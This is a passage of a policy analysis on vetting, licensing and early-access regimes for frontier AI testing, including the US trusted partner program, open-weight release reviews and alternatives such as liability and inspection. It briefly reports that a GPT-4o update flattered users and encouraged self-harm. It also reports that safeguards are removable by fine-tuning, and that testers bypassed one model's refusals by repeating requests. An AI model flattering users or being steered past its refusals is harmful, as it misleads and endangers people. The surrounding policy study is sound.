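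The administration has a better case for moving quickly. Hospitals and utilities benefit from having a few weeks to repair their systems before a model with strong hacking skills goes on sale, and the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools. A senior official gave a similar reason for reviewing models before foreign partners receive them, which was to make sure American systems are secure first.

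Long reviews also put American developers at a disadvantage if foreign developers don't face them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration trying to contain security risks without losing the technology race to China. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, responded that America would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down".

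This argument supports short deadlines and a flexible process more than it supports unpublished rules, which can slow companies down. A developer that knew the criteria could prepare its paperwork and choose suitable partners while still training the model, instead of having to ask, as it does now.

### Smaller laboratories, a letter and a lawsuit

Secrecy affects small companies that build powerful models differently from those that want to use them. A small developer may not know whether its model is covered. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. This may not matter to many small developers for now, since companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios's sources.

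The more immediate risk for a small company without early access is losing clients to a competitor that has it. If two firms search clients' software for flaws and only one is a trusted partner, that firm can offer findings from the newest model weeks before its competitor can, and may keep those clients afterwards. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in its analysis of the order that the program could create such a tiered market. A firm that is left out has no published standard to work towards and no known way to appeal, while a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax has both.

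In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the coalition. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and that smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). They were right that information was unequal, since some competitors had seen the rules and others had not. It is harder to tell whether any small company has yet lost customers or investment as a result.

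A lawsuit against federal agencies also concerns the lack of disclosure. Hale (2026) reported the suit on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* and cited criticism of the framework by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. The suit raises the possibility that the administration is using the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. That possibility is a reason to disclose the records, but it is not evidence of corruption.

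The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which an administration secretly makes its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other party. It also notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which gives the company grounds to wonder whether officials judge its models on security alone. The think tank accepts that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders cannot find out whether it was.

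Not all critics of the secrecy want more regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, objected to leaving oversight with the national security agencies.

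The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. A secret voluntary system can be both too strong and too weak, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse, while one that officials never invited may not take part at all.

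### Proposed criteria, and a new way to apply

CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) observed that no criteria had been established for trusted partners, which makes it impossible to assess whether an organization is eligible. The government does not appear to have published any since.

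The federation proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, write and publish criteria based on an organization's function, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A regional electricity company might then qualify because of the equipment it protects, even if it is not an important customer of the developer.

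It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while leaving the final decision to government agencies. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. They do depend on the government, so they could more easily resist pressure from a developer than from the Defense Department.

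Anthropic has meanwhile made its own process more open. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Successful applicants face fewer of the automatic filters that block hacking requests. Existing Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a separate program.

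An application process gives a small security firm a better chance than a list of invited partners. It also complicates CNBC's prediction that the government would have to approve each participant. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organizations and said it was working with the government to admit more, including international ones. By October, security teams were applying to Anthropic for the same model. Officials may still privately review whom Anthropic admits, but the company still receives the applications.

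### How independent evaluators get access

Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide for independent evaluators. Its stated purposes for early access are secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, and an organization that tests, for example, whether models deceive their users might serve neither purpose. No federal rule requires developers to give evaluators access or sets the qualifications evaluators must have.

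Even an experienced government evaluator can lose early access to models. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official explained to Politico that the developers are "American companies" and that the policy applies to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1.

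The request concerned the order of testing and did not permanently exclude the institute. But a delay can make an evaluation less useful, because it leaves the developer less time before release to fix the problems evaluators find. The institute had also studied models that exceeded the limits of their tests, and a second government might want to use that experience.

The American counterpart is a center within NIST that relies on voluntary agreements. In May it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's job is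 to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the June order, NIST only advises on the classified process.

CAISI has had an unstable year. Its first director of 2026, hired in April, lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's head has been acting director since. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

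In November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials in reporting that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why the center had stopped publishing its research. Without published results, outsiders can't easily tell which side is right.

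Private evaluators still need a developer's invitation. CAISSI may sign voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers, but such an agreement does not oblige a developer to provide a model. Illinois's audit requirement is a partial exception, though auditors will check a company's compliance and won't necessarily test its unreleased models.

| Route to early access | Who decides | What the public rules provide |
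|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic | Security teams may apply for one of three levels |
| Trusted partner program | Developers and the federal government | Two broad aims, but no criteria |
| CAISSI evaluation | The developer and CAISSI, by agreement | No duty on developers to take part |
| UK AI Security Institute evaluation | The developer, which the White House has asked to wait for US tests | No duty on developers to take part |
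| Private evaluation | The developer | No federal standard for evaluators |

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission once its weights are public. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights became public on June 16, and any laboratory with enough computing power could have done the same. But such tests come too late to affect the release. Evaluators can test a closed model early enough to affect its release only if the developer agrees, and a developer that dislikes one evaluator's conclusions can invite a different one next time.

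## What the cases show about safety and about newcomers

The trusted partner program keeps its criteria secret, while the other regimes described so far publish theirs. Some of the published criteria are much better indicators than others of whether an organization will test carefully, and some are much easier for a newcomer to meet.

| Regime | Who is vetted | Main criteria | Criteria public? | Withdrawal and appeal | How a newcomer gets in |
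|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | Investigators, mainly by the sponsor | Training and experience | Yes | FDA can stop a trial or disqualify an investigator, who can have a hearing | Files an application and waits 30 days; may hire an experienced contractor |
| British phase 1 accreditation | Trial units that volunteer | Facilities, procedures, staff qualifications, emergency drills | Yes | MHRA can suspend accreditation, but trials may continue | Can run trials while working towards accreditation |
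| US select agents | Laboratories, private owners, everyone with access | Security, containment, training, criminal and legal records | Yes | Government can suspend or revoke registration; 30 days to appeal | Applies on the usual terms, but pays for compliance first |
| California automated vehicles | Companies and their drivers | Insurance, driving records, safety case, test miles | Yes | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke permits; company can demand a hearing | Starts with a driver in the car and builds a record |
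| FAST Act exemption | Vehicle manufacturers, without a review | Certified production before December 4, 2015 | Yes | No permit to withdraw, though NHTSA can order recalls | Cannot qualify; must use another route |
| State AI laws | Nobody before testing | Computing power and revenue decide a developer's duties | Yes | No permit to withdraw, but large developers risk fines | Starts without permission |
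| Trusted partner program | Organizations that want early access | Two broad aims | No | No known appeal | Depends on a developer and the government choosing it |

The pathogen rules are the strictest of these regimes but are open to newcomers, while the FAST Act exemption is closed to newcomers even though its requirements are much less demanding.

### Conduct, size and history

Some criteria depend on what an organization does, such as rehearsing emergencies or monitoring its tests. Others depend on how much it earns or how long it has been in business.

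A conduct criterion can improve safety even if it does little to separate careful applicants from careless ones, because applicants have to take the precaution to qualify. A trial unit that rehearses a medical emergency only to win accreditation is still better prepared for one. A revenue or production requirement doesn't make anyone more careful, so it improves safety only if large or old companies already test more carefully than others, which nobody has shown for AI developers.

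However, officials can check a company's conduct more easily on paper than in practice, as Biotrial's authorization in Rennes showed. A company's history is a more useful criterion if newcomers can build a record, as they can in California but not under the FAST Act. Building a record on public roads exposes other people to some risk, so this approach depends on the early stages being fairly safe.

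### A screening example

Suppose 100 organizations apply for permission to run dangerous tests, and 10 of them are careless. The authority rejects 80% of the careless applicants and 10% of the careful ones.

| | Careful | Careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Rejected | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Admitted | 81 | 2 | 83 |

Vetting cuts the share of careless testers from 10% to 2.4% by turning away eight careless organizations, but it also turns away nine careful ones. Leaving aside the cost of the vetting itself, this is worthwhile if the eight would have done more harm than the nine would have done good.

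The result depends heavily on how many applicants are careless. If only one in 100 were, the same procedure would keep out an average of 0.8 careless applicants and 9.9 careful ones per 100 applicants. For the procedure to be worthwhile, each careless tester would then have to do about 12 times as much harm as a careful one does good. That is possible only if the worst accidents are catastrophic rather than just expensive.

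It also matters which careful applicants the authority rejects. Suppose 20 of the 90 careful applicants are newcomers, and all nine rejected by mistake are among them because officials distrust applicants without a record. The error rate is still 10% overall, but it is 45% for newcomers and zero for established firms.

Nobody has measured these error rates for any of the regimes compared here. The Federal Select Agent Program counts the people it refuses, but that number doesn't show how many unsuitable people its check misses.

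The example also leaves out organizations that become careless after admission. Managers leave, deadlines get tighter, and firms drop precautions that have never seemed necessary. If 5% of the careful firms became careless each year, about six of the 83 admitted firms would be careless after one year and ten after two. That is 12%, a higher share than among the original applicants. Without vetting, though, 19 of the 100 applicants would be careless after two years.

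Now suppose that inspectors visit every firm at the end of each year, find half of the careless ones and stop them from testing. If firms were also vetted at entry, three or four careless firms would remain after each round. Without vetting, about seven would remain after the first round but only four or five after the fourth. Vetting therefore makes the most difference in the first few years. Over a longer period, safety depends more on how often inspectors come and what they can find. The pathogen regime uses both vetting and inspections.

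### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Rules can also exclude newcomers without any official rejecting them. Suppose compliance costs every tester $2 million a year, and compare two firms that each make a 15% profit before paying it.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| Profit before the cost | $1.5 million | $1.5 billion |
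| Profit after the cost | Loss of $0.5 million | $1.498 billion |

The small firm would have to raise its prices, find investors willing to cover the loss, or stop testing. The large firm would hardly be affected, and might gain customers if the small one closed.

Real costs can be much higher. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of 204 medical device makers, most of them early-stage, whose average cost for the FDA's review was $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one. These figures cover product approval, which can include clinical trials, so vetting only the operator should usually cost less.

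Comparing a cost with a firm's revenue can overstate the burden. For the well-funded start-up in the earlier comparison of AI laws, a $2 million cost would be 10% of revenue but only 0.13% of research spending. The firms that would struggle are those with little revenue and few investors, such as small evaluators and university spin-offs.

Small AI developers can reduce their compliance costs by sharing an approved test site, as small drug companies do. If 40 developers shared a site that spent $2 million a year on compliance, each would pay $50,000, or 0.5% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in annual revenue. Exempting small firms, as the state AI laws do, removes the cost but also any protection the rule would have provided against careless small firms.

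### Do incumbents write the rules?

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of why regulation favours established firms in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. Limiting entry keeps the gains among existing firms, whereas a cash subsidy attracts new rivals who want a share of it. Stigler thought the public rarely resists because each voter loses too little to bother learning about the issue.

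Stigler pointed out that the federal board that regulated airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking firms in operation fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, even though the freight they carried grew immensely. His statistical tests were weaker evidence. He examined when American states began to license 11 occupations, expecting larger and more urban occupations to obtain licensing earlier. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust".

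The theory also doesn't explain well why regulation begins. ProMarket (2021), an online economics publication, pointed out that industries have opposed new regulation too often for the theory to fit the evidence.

Stigler's theory only partly fits AI. OpenAI's chief executive called for licensing in 2023, as the theory might predict, but opposed government approval of releases two years later. The state laws also put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. Stigler noted that politics can favour small firms, since they have votes and allies too. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. The revenue thresholds in the AI laws may partly result from the same kind of politics. A licensing agency with secret or vague criteria would be more like the airline board, because established firms could influence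 its decisions without the public noticing.

### Advantages that need no capture

A regulator can favour established firms even if they have no political influence over it. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including drugs the agency had not approved, which most earlier research had left out. It used companies' lobbying budgets to test whether political influence mattered.

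Large firms got faster approvals, but the study found no consistent evidence that political influence was the reason. The FDA's familiarity with companies that had applied before accounted for 30% to 55% of the advantage. Carpenter and colleagues argue that officials are less uncertain about a company they know, so it may get a quicker decision even if its safety record is slightly below average.

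This seems likely to apply to AI. A licensing agency would deal repeatedly with the same few large developers and get to know their staff and methods, but it would know little about a start-up. The effect should be strongest where officials have to judge something broad, such as whether a company has a good safety culture. They need less familiarity with a company to check something specific, such as whether a test network is connected to the internet.

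*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker and colleagues, 2010), a later paper by some of the same researchers, analysed 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Drugs that reached the market for a disease later had waited longer for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order of entry went with 3.6 more months of expected review. This pattern depended heavily on characteristics of the disease and apparently not on those of the company, which counts against regulatory capture. The researchers favour the explanation that patients put less pressure on the FDA once they have a first treatment.

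AI testing has no close equivalent to these patients, so we can infer little from the 3.6 months about how long a new AI company would wait. The sample also contains only approved drugs, so we can't use it to learn whom the FDA refused. Medical devices show the opposite pattern. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later devices of that kind. The delay cost the first device's maker at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

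The American government's interventions in June 2026 look more like the device pattern, since they delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies at the frontier. If officials learn from those cases, later developers may have an easier time, but only if those developers find out what the officials learned, which is less likely when rules are unpublished.

### Concentration after Europe's privacy law

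Customers can also give established firms an advantage. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organizations use personal data, has applied since May 2018 and does not require a licence. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examined its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing as a French user, and recorded each site's suppliers.

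One week after enforcement began, websites used about 15% fewer suppliers and were more likely to keep the large ones. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly would score 10,000. The score rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. It was low because the researchers counted many kinds of service as one market. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one of them, 98.9% kept Google's.

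Overall concentration returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, although concentration in advertising remained 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the later figures, because the industry was changing quickly for other reasons. Regulators also did not fine the industry until the end of 2020, so stricter enforcement might have had a larger or longer-lasting effect. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration, as they report in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*.

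For AI, the lesson applies to markets in which one company is held responsible for another's mistakes. A developer that could be penalized if an evaluator isolates a test badly may prefer a famous evaluator to a new one, even if the new one is just as careful. Accreditation could help the new evaluator by giving the developer another reason to trust it. The studies provide much less evidence about whether a law would stop someone from founding an AI laboratory.

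### When licensing saves lives

The case for vetting is strongest where researchers can show that it prevented harm. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides unusually good evidence. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states and at least a dozen cities and towns began requiring midwives to be licensed. The researchers compared how deaths among mothers changed after each law with how they changed in places without a new law.

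Licensing reduced maternal mortality by 7% to 8%, or roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 live births, from a starting rate of about 700. To check whether general improvements in hygiene were responsible, the researchers looked at deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, and found that the licensing laws did not explain them.

Many campaigners for these laws were doctors, who competed with midwives for patients. Some wanted to abolish midwifery, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. The laws saved lives even though they suited a rival profession, so support from OpenAI or Anthropic is not enough to show that a rule is useless.

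Licensing doesn't always improve quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition on an online platform, but not with higher customer satisfaction. The study measured satisfaction by reviews and whether customers used the platform again. Neither measure would reveal a rare danger or harm to a neighbour, so the study is weak evidence about licensing for tests that endanger outsiders.

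Most AI testing is unregulated, as early midwifery was, and a first set of rules might prevent some basic mistakes. But one doctor or midwife was usually responsible for each birth, and deaths were common enough to count, whereas catastrophic AI accidents would be too rare for a similar study. Health officials also knew some of the precautions that mattered, and North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands years before it required a licence. AI regulators similarly know some ways to isolate and monitor a test, but they know much less about how to predict what a new model will do.

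### Liability instead of permission

Critics of vetting can reply that the threat of paying damages would make testers careful without keeping anyone out. Rogers offers some support for this from medical devices. He compared established types of device that the FDA had moved into a less strict category with similar types that it had not moved.

When the FDA removed most of its requirements for a group of moderate-risk devices, 72% more new firms entered. Yearly hospitalizations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison group, probably because manufacturers lost the protection from some lawsuits that FDA clearance had given them. When a later reform removed requirements from devices whose makers already faced such lawsuits, safety did not measurably change.

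These results do not transfer easily to AI. The devices were familiar, and Rogers estimates that removing requirements in this way improves safety only once a type of device is about 63 years old. Frontier models are often less than a year old. The improvements also came mainly from large firms. A small firm can go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

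Suppose a test has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law. The expected damage is $1 million, so removing the risk is worth up to that much. But a firm with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000. It has little financial reason to buy a $100,000 safeguard that would remove the risk.

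| Possible damage | Expected damage | Expected loss of a firm with $10 million | Expected loss of a firm with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $10,000 | $1 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10,000 | $10 million |

Liability gives the richer firm the right incentive for a $1 billion accident, but for a $100 billion accident, even that firm would bear only a tenth of the expected damage. Compensation also can't undo deaths, and victims can't sue over an intrusion they never notice.

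### Insurance and inspection

Compulsory insurance could make small firms take more of the damage they cause into account. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required oil and gas drillers to buy cover for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set premiums partly by each driller's history of safe operations. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental performance improved substantially, but they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

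Insurance therefore excludes some small firms too. In the example above, an insurer would have to charge at least $1 million to cover the $1 billion risk, which is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million. If the insurer didn't know the firm and put the chance of an accident at one in 200, the premium would be at least $5 million. A careful newcomer would again pay more because it has no record.

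Premiums have an advantage over a fixed compliance fee because a firm can lower them by running safer tests. But insurers would have few past AI accidents to base prices on, and a fault in one widely used model could lead many clients to file claims at once. An insurer that could not pay a $100 billion claim would be judgment-proof too. Lawmakers could require less coverage, as California does for automated vehicles, where it requires $5 million, but the firm would then have little reason to worry about damage above the required amount.

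Inspection works before an accident happens and regardless of what a firm owns. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Random selection matters because inspectors often go where they expect trouble, which can make inspected workplaces look more dangerous. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no discernible effect on the firms' survival, sales or employment.

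Workplace injuries are common, and inspectors know many of their causes. The closest equivalents in AI testing are faults in containment and monitoring. Inspectors would need at least a register of testers to know where to look for these faults.

Liability, insurance and inspection could together replace much of the vetting for tests whose worst result is a damaged network or a large bill. They are less adequate where a single test could kill many people or cause more damage than any firm or insurer could pay for. A first inspection after such a test would come too late, so someone independent has to check the containment beforehand and be able to refuse permission. This check is an entry condition, but lawmakers could limit it to the few kinds of test that carry this risk.

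## Criteria that small and open-weight AI developers could meet

An authority can normally stop an approved tester's work by withdrawing the approval. A pathogen laboratory that loses its registration, for example, must stop using its pathogens and secure them. A developer that has published a model's weights can't secure them, because other people have copies.

### After the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A regulator could ask websites to remove a dangerous open-weight model, which would make it harder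 to find, but existing copies would still work.

Users can also change those copies. They can delete the filters that come with a model, and fine-tuning can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues warn that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Sometimes an attacker needs less than that. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by repeating the request a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

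Few users need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can remove them and republish the model for everyone else.

American licensing would also miss many of the most important developers. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The White House's voluntary review exempts open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials may include them later. Even then, Chinese companies would have little reason to take part, because the review relies on developers wanting the US government's goodwill, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework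 means for China*. China could regulate its own developers, but its government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

The United States has more power over American companies that run Chinese models for customers. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting them do so only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule could limit the use of the largest models, because most people don't own enough hardware to run them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can also work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. These measures restrict hosts and users, so any control over what the developer does with a model has to apply before it publishes the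 weights.

### The case for leaving open-weight developers alone

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need to read and alter its parameters, and part of AISI's research depends on this. Publishing the weights also lets many more people look for faults. An organization with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on its own computers, and the developer can't later change or withdraw that copy.

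Open-weight models also compete on price. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per hacking task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, on tasks that both models solved every time. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argues that lower costs benefit companies in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

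These are good reasons to let developers publish weights, but most are compatible with a check before publication. A researcher who receives a model two months late can still study it. Delay matters more to a small developer with competitors, and a refusal would remove the benefits altogether.

In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (2024), Bateman, Baer and colleagues found no compelling evidence that a major company had published an open model it clearly should have withheld. They called this judgment tentative, and models have since become far better at hacking. They also supported "precautionary friction", such as releasing a model in stages, for some of the most capable models. A more recent commentary in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but would require their developers to reduce risks to the same standard as other developers.

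### Matching the duties to the test

A tester's duties could depend on how dangerous the test is instead of how large the company is. Biologists, for example, can handle harmless microbes on an open bench at biosafety level 1, but must handle Ebola virus in a sealed laboratory at level 4. Similarly, an AI company could test a model's tax advice without permission. But even a company with five employees would need an isolated network, live monitoring and a rehearsed way to shut the test down if it tested the model's hacking ability with the safeguards off. This approach would exempt most of what small firms do, while keeping the containment checks that might have prevented the Anthropic incidents.

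Somebody has to classify a test before anyone knows what the model can do, and the developer saves money by choosing a low class. A regulator could audit a sample of these classifications, as the new American board may do for pathogen research.

A regulator also has to choose how to measure hazard. Tse and colleagues would compare each model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation before release and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This is generous to small developers, but a model doesn't become harmless because a rival has built a better one. A fixed measure, such as whether a model can take over a particular simulated network, would avoid that problem. But like a fixed compute threshold, it would eventually cover small firms, as Ball (2025) warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance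 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator could raise a fixed threshold once models that reach it are freely available, since another such model would then add little risk.

Regulators could also give newcomers provisional permission, with strict limits at first and looser ones as they earn them, as California does with permits for automated vehicles. A company might start by testing only on simulated networks, running a few copies of the model at a time, with someone watching every run. After three months without a serious incident, it could run longer tests with less supervision. The company would need no history to start, and the limits would keep early mistakes small. However, the regulator would have to check how hard the company looks for incidents.

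This approach suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because the regulator can tighten the limits on a closed model again at any stage. A good record in contained tests doesn't predict what strangers will do with a model once its weights are public. Developers can add stages before they publish the weights, which gives them more chances to stop. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered broader access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. However, Z.ai itself decided when to move to each new stage. This account comes from the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai helped to write.

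### Using somebody else's facility

A small developer could run its dangerous tests inside an approved host's facility, much as a small drug company can hire a contract research organization. The regulator would inspect the host's isolation, monitoring and security, so the developer would only have to identify its staff and submit a test plan. The host should also be required to assess each plan independently and refuse unsafe ones, as accredited British trial units must assess their clients' trials.

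A mistake by the host can affect all its clients, as Irregular's configuration error did, so regulators would need to inspect hosts more often than they inspect ordinary testers. Because clients pay the host, it may be reluctant to turn them away. A host that stores several companies' unpublished weights is also an attractive target for thieves.

Governments could run shared facilities themselves and give small developers priority. AISI already has suitable cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring how far a model can carry out an attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not block hacking. A public facility could offer small developers similar tests before publication,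 and it would have no commercial interest in the results.

Its main weakness is capacity. If the government hired too few testers, small firms could wait for months while large ones used their own laboratories. Public testers can also be unstable. The American center, for example, lost two directors between April and July 2026. Some developers may not want to give a government a model that is good at hacking. AISI's ranges also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company.

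### One review before publication

The four designs above only make tests safer. A one-time review could settle whether a developer should publish the weights. Reviewers would try to make the model as dangerous as possible, for example by removing its safeguards and fine-tuning it for hacking. They would then compare it with models that anyone can already download.

Tse and colleagues describe three outcomes of the review. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if people modify the model, and the developer can publish it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Because the review is a form of artifact approval, a new company would not need a track record to pass.

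Few developers appear to do this work voluntarily. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on one measure of practical biological knowledge, but other open-weight models performed comparably. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have kept little of this ability from the public.

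*Beyond the Binary* (2026) is stricter, arguing that developers must not release a model if they can't do so safely. Read literally, this could rule out most highly capable open-weight models, since no known safeguard reliably withstands determined fine-tuning. Asking how much risk a release would add is more practical, but reviewers would also need to track the total, because many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

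Reviewers can test only the modifications they think of, and someone may invent a better one after publication. Refusing approval also achieves little if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model the following week.

In the United States, a mandatory review would raise the same free speech questions as other licences for publishing weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. A deadline for decisions would especially help small developers, which are least able to withstand an open-ended wait.

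### What the EU's AI Act offers

The closest law in force is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Amendments to it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act does not require a general licence for testing. It mostly exempts research and testing done before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

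Companies can volunteer for a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which they develop and test an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Every European Union member state must set up at least one, alone or with other states. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to August 2, 2027.

Small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited revenue or assets, get priority and generally pay nothing. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. The authority can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

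The EU's AI Office may also open its own sandbox, with priority for start-ups and other firms with fewer than 750 employees. It would mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. A start-up that adapted another company's model would usually have to use a national sandbox.

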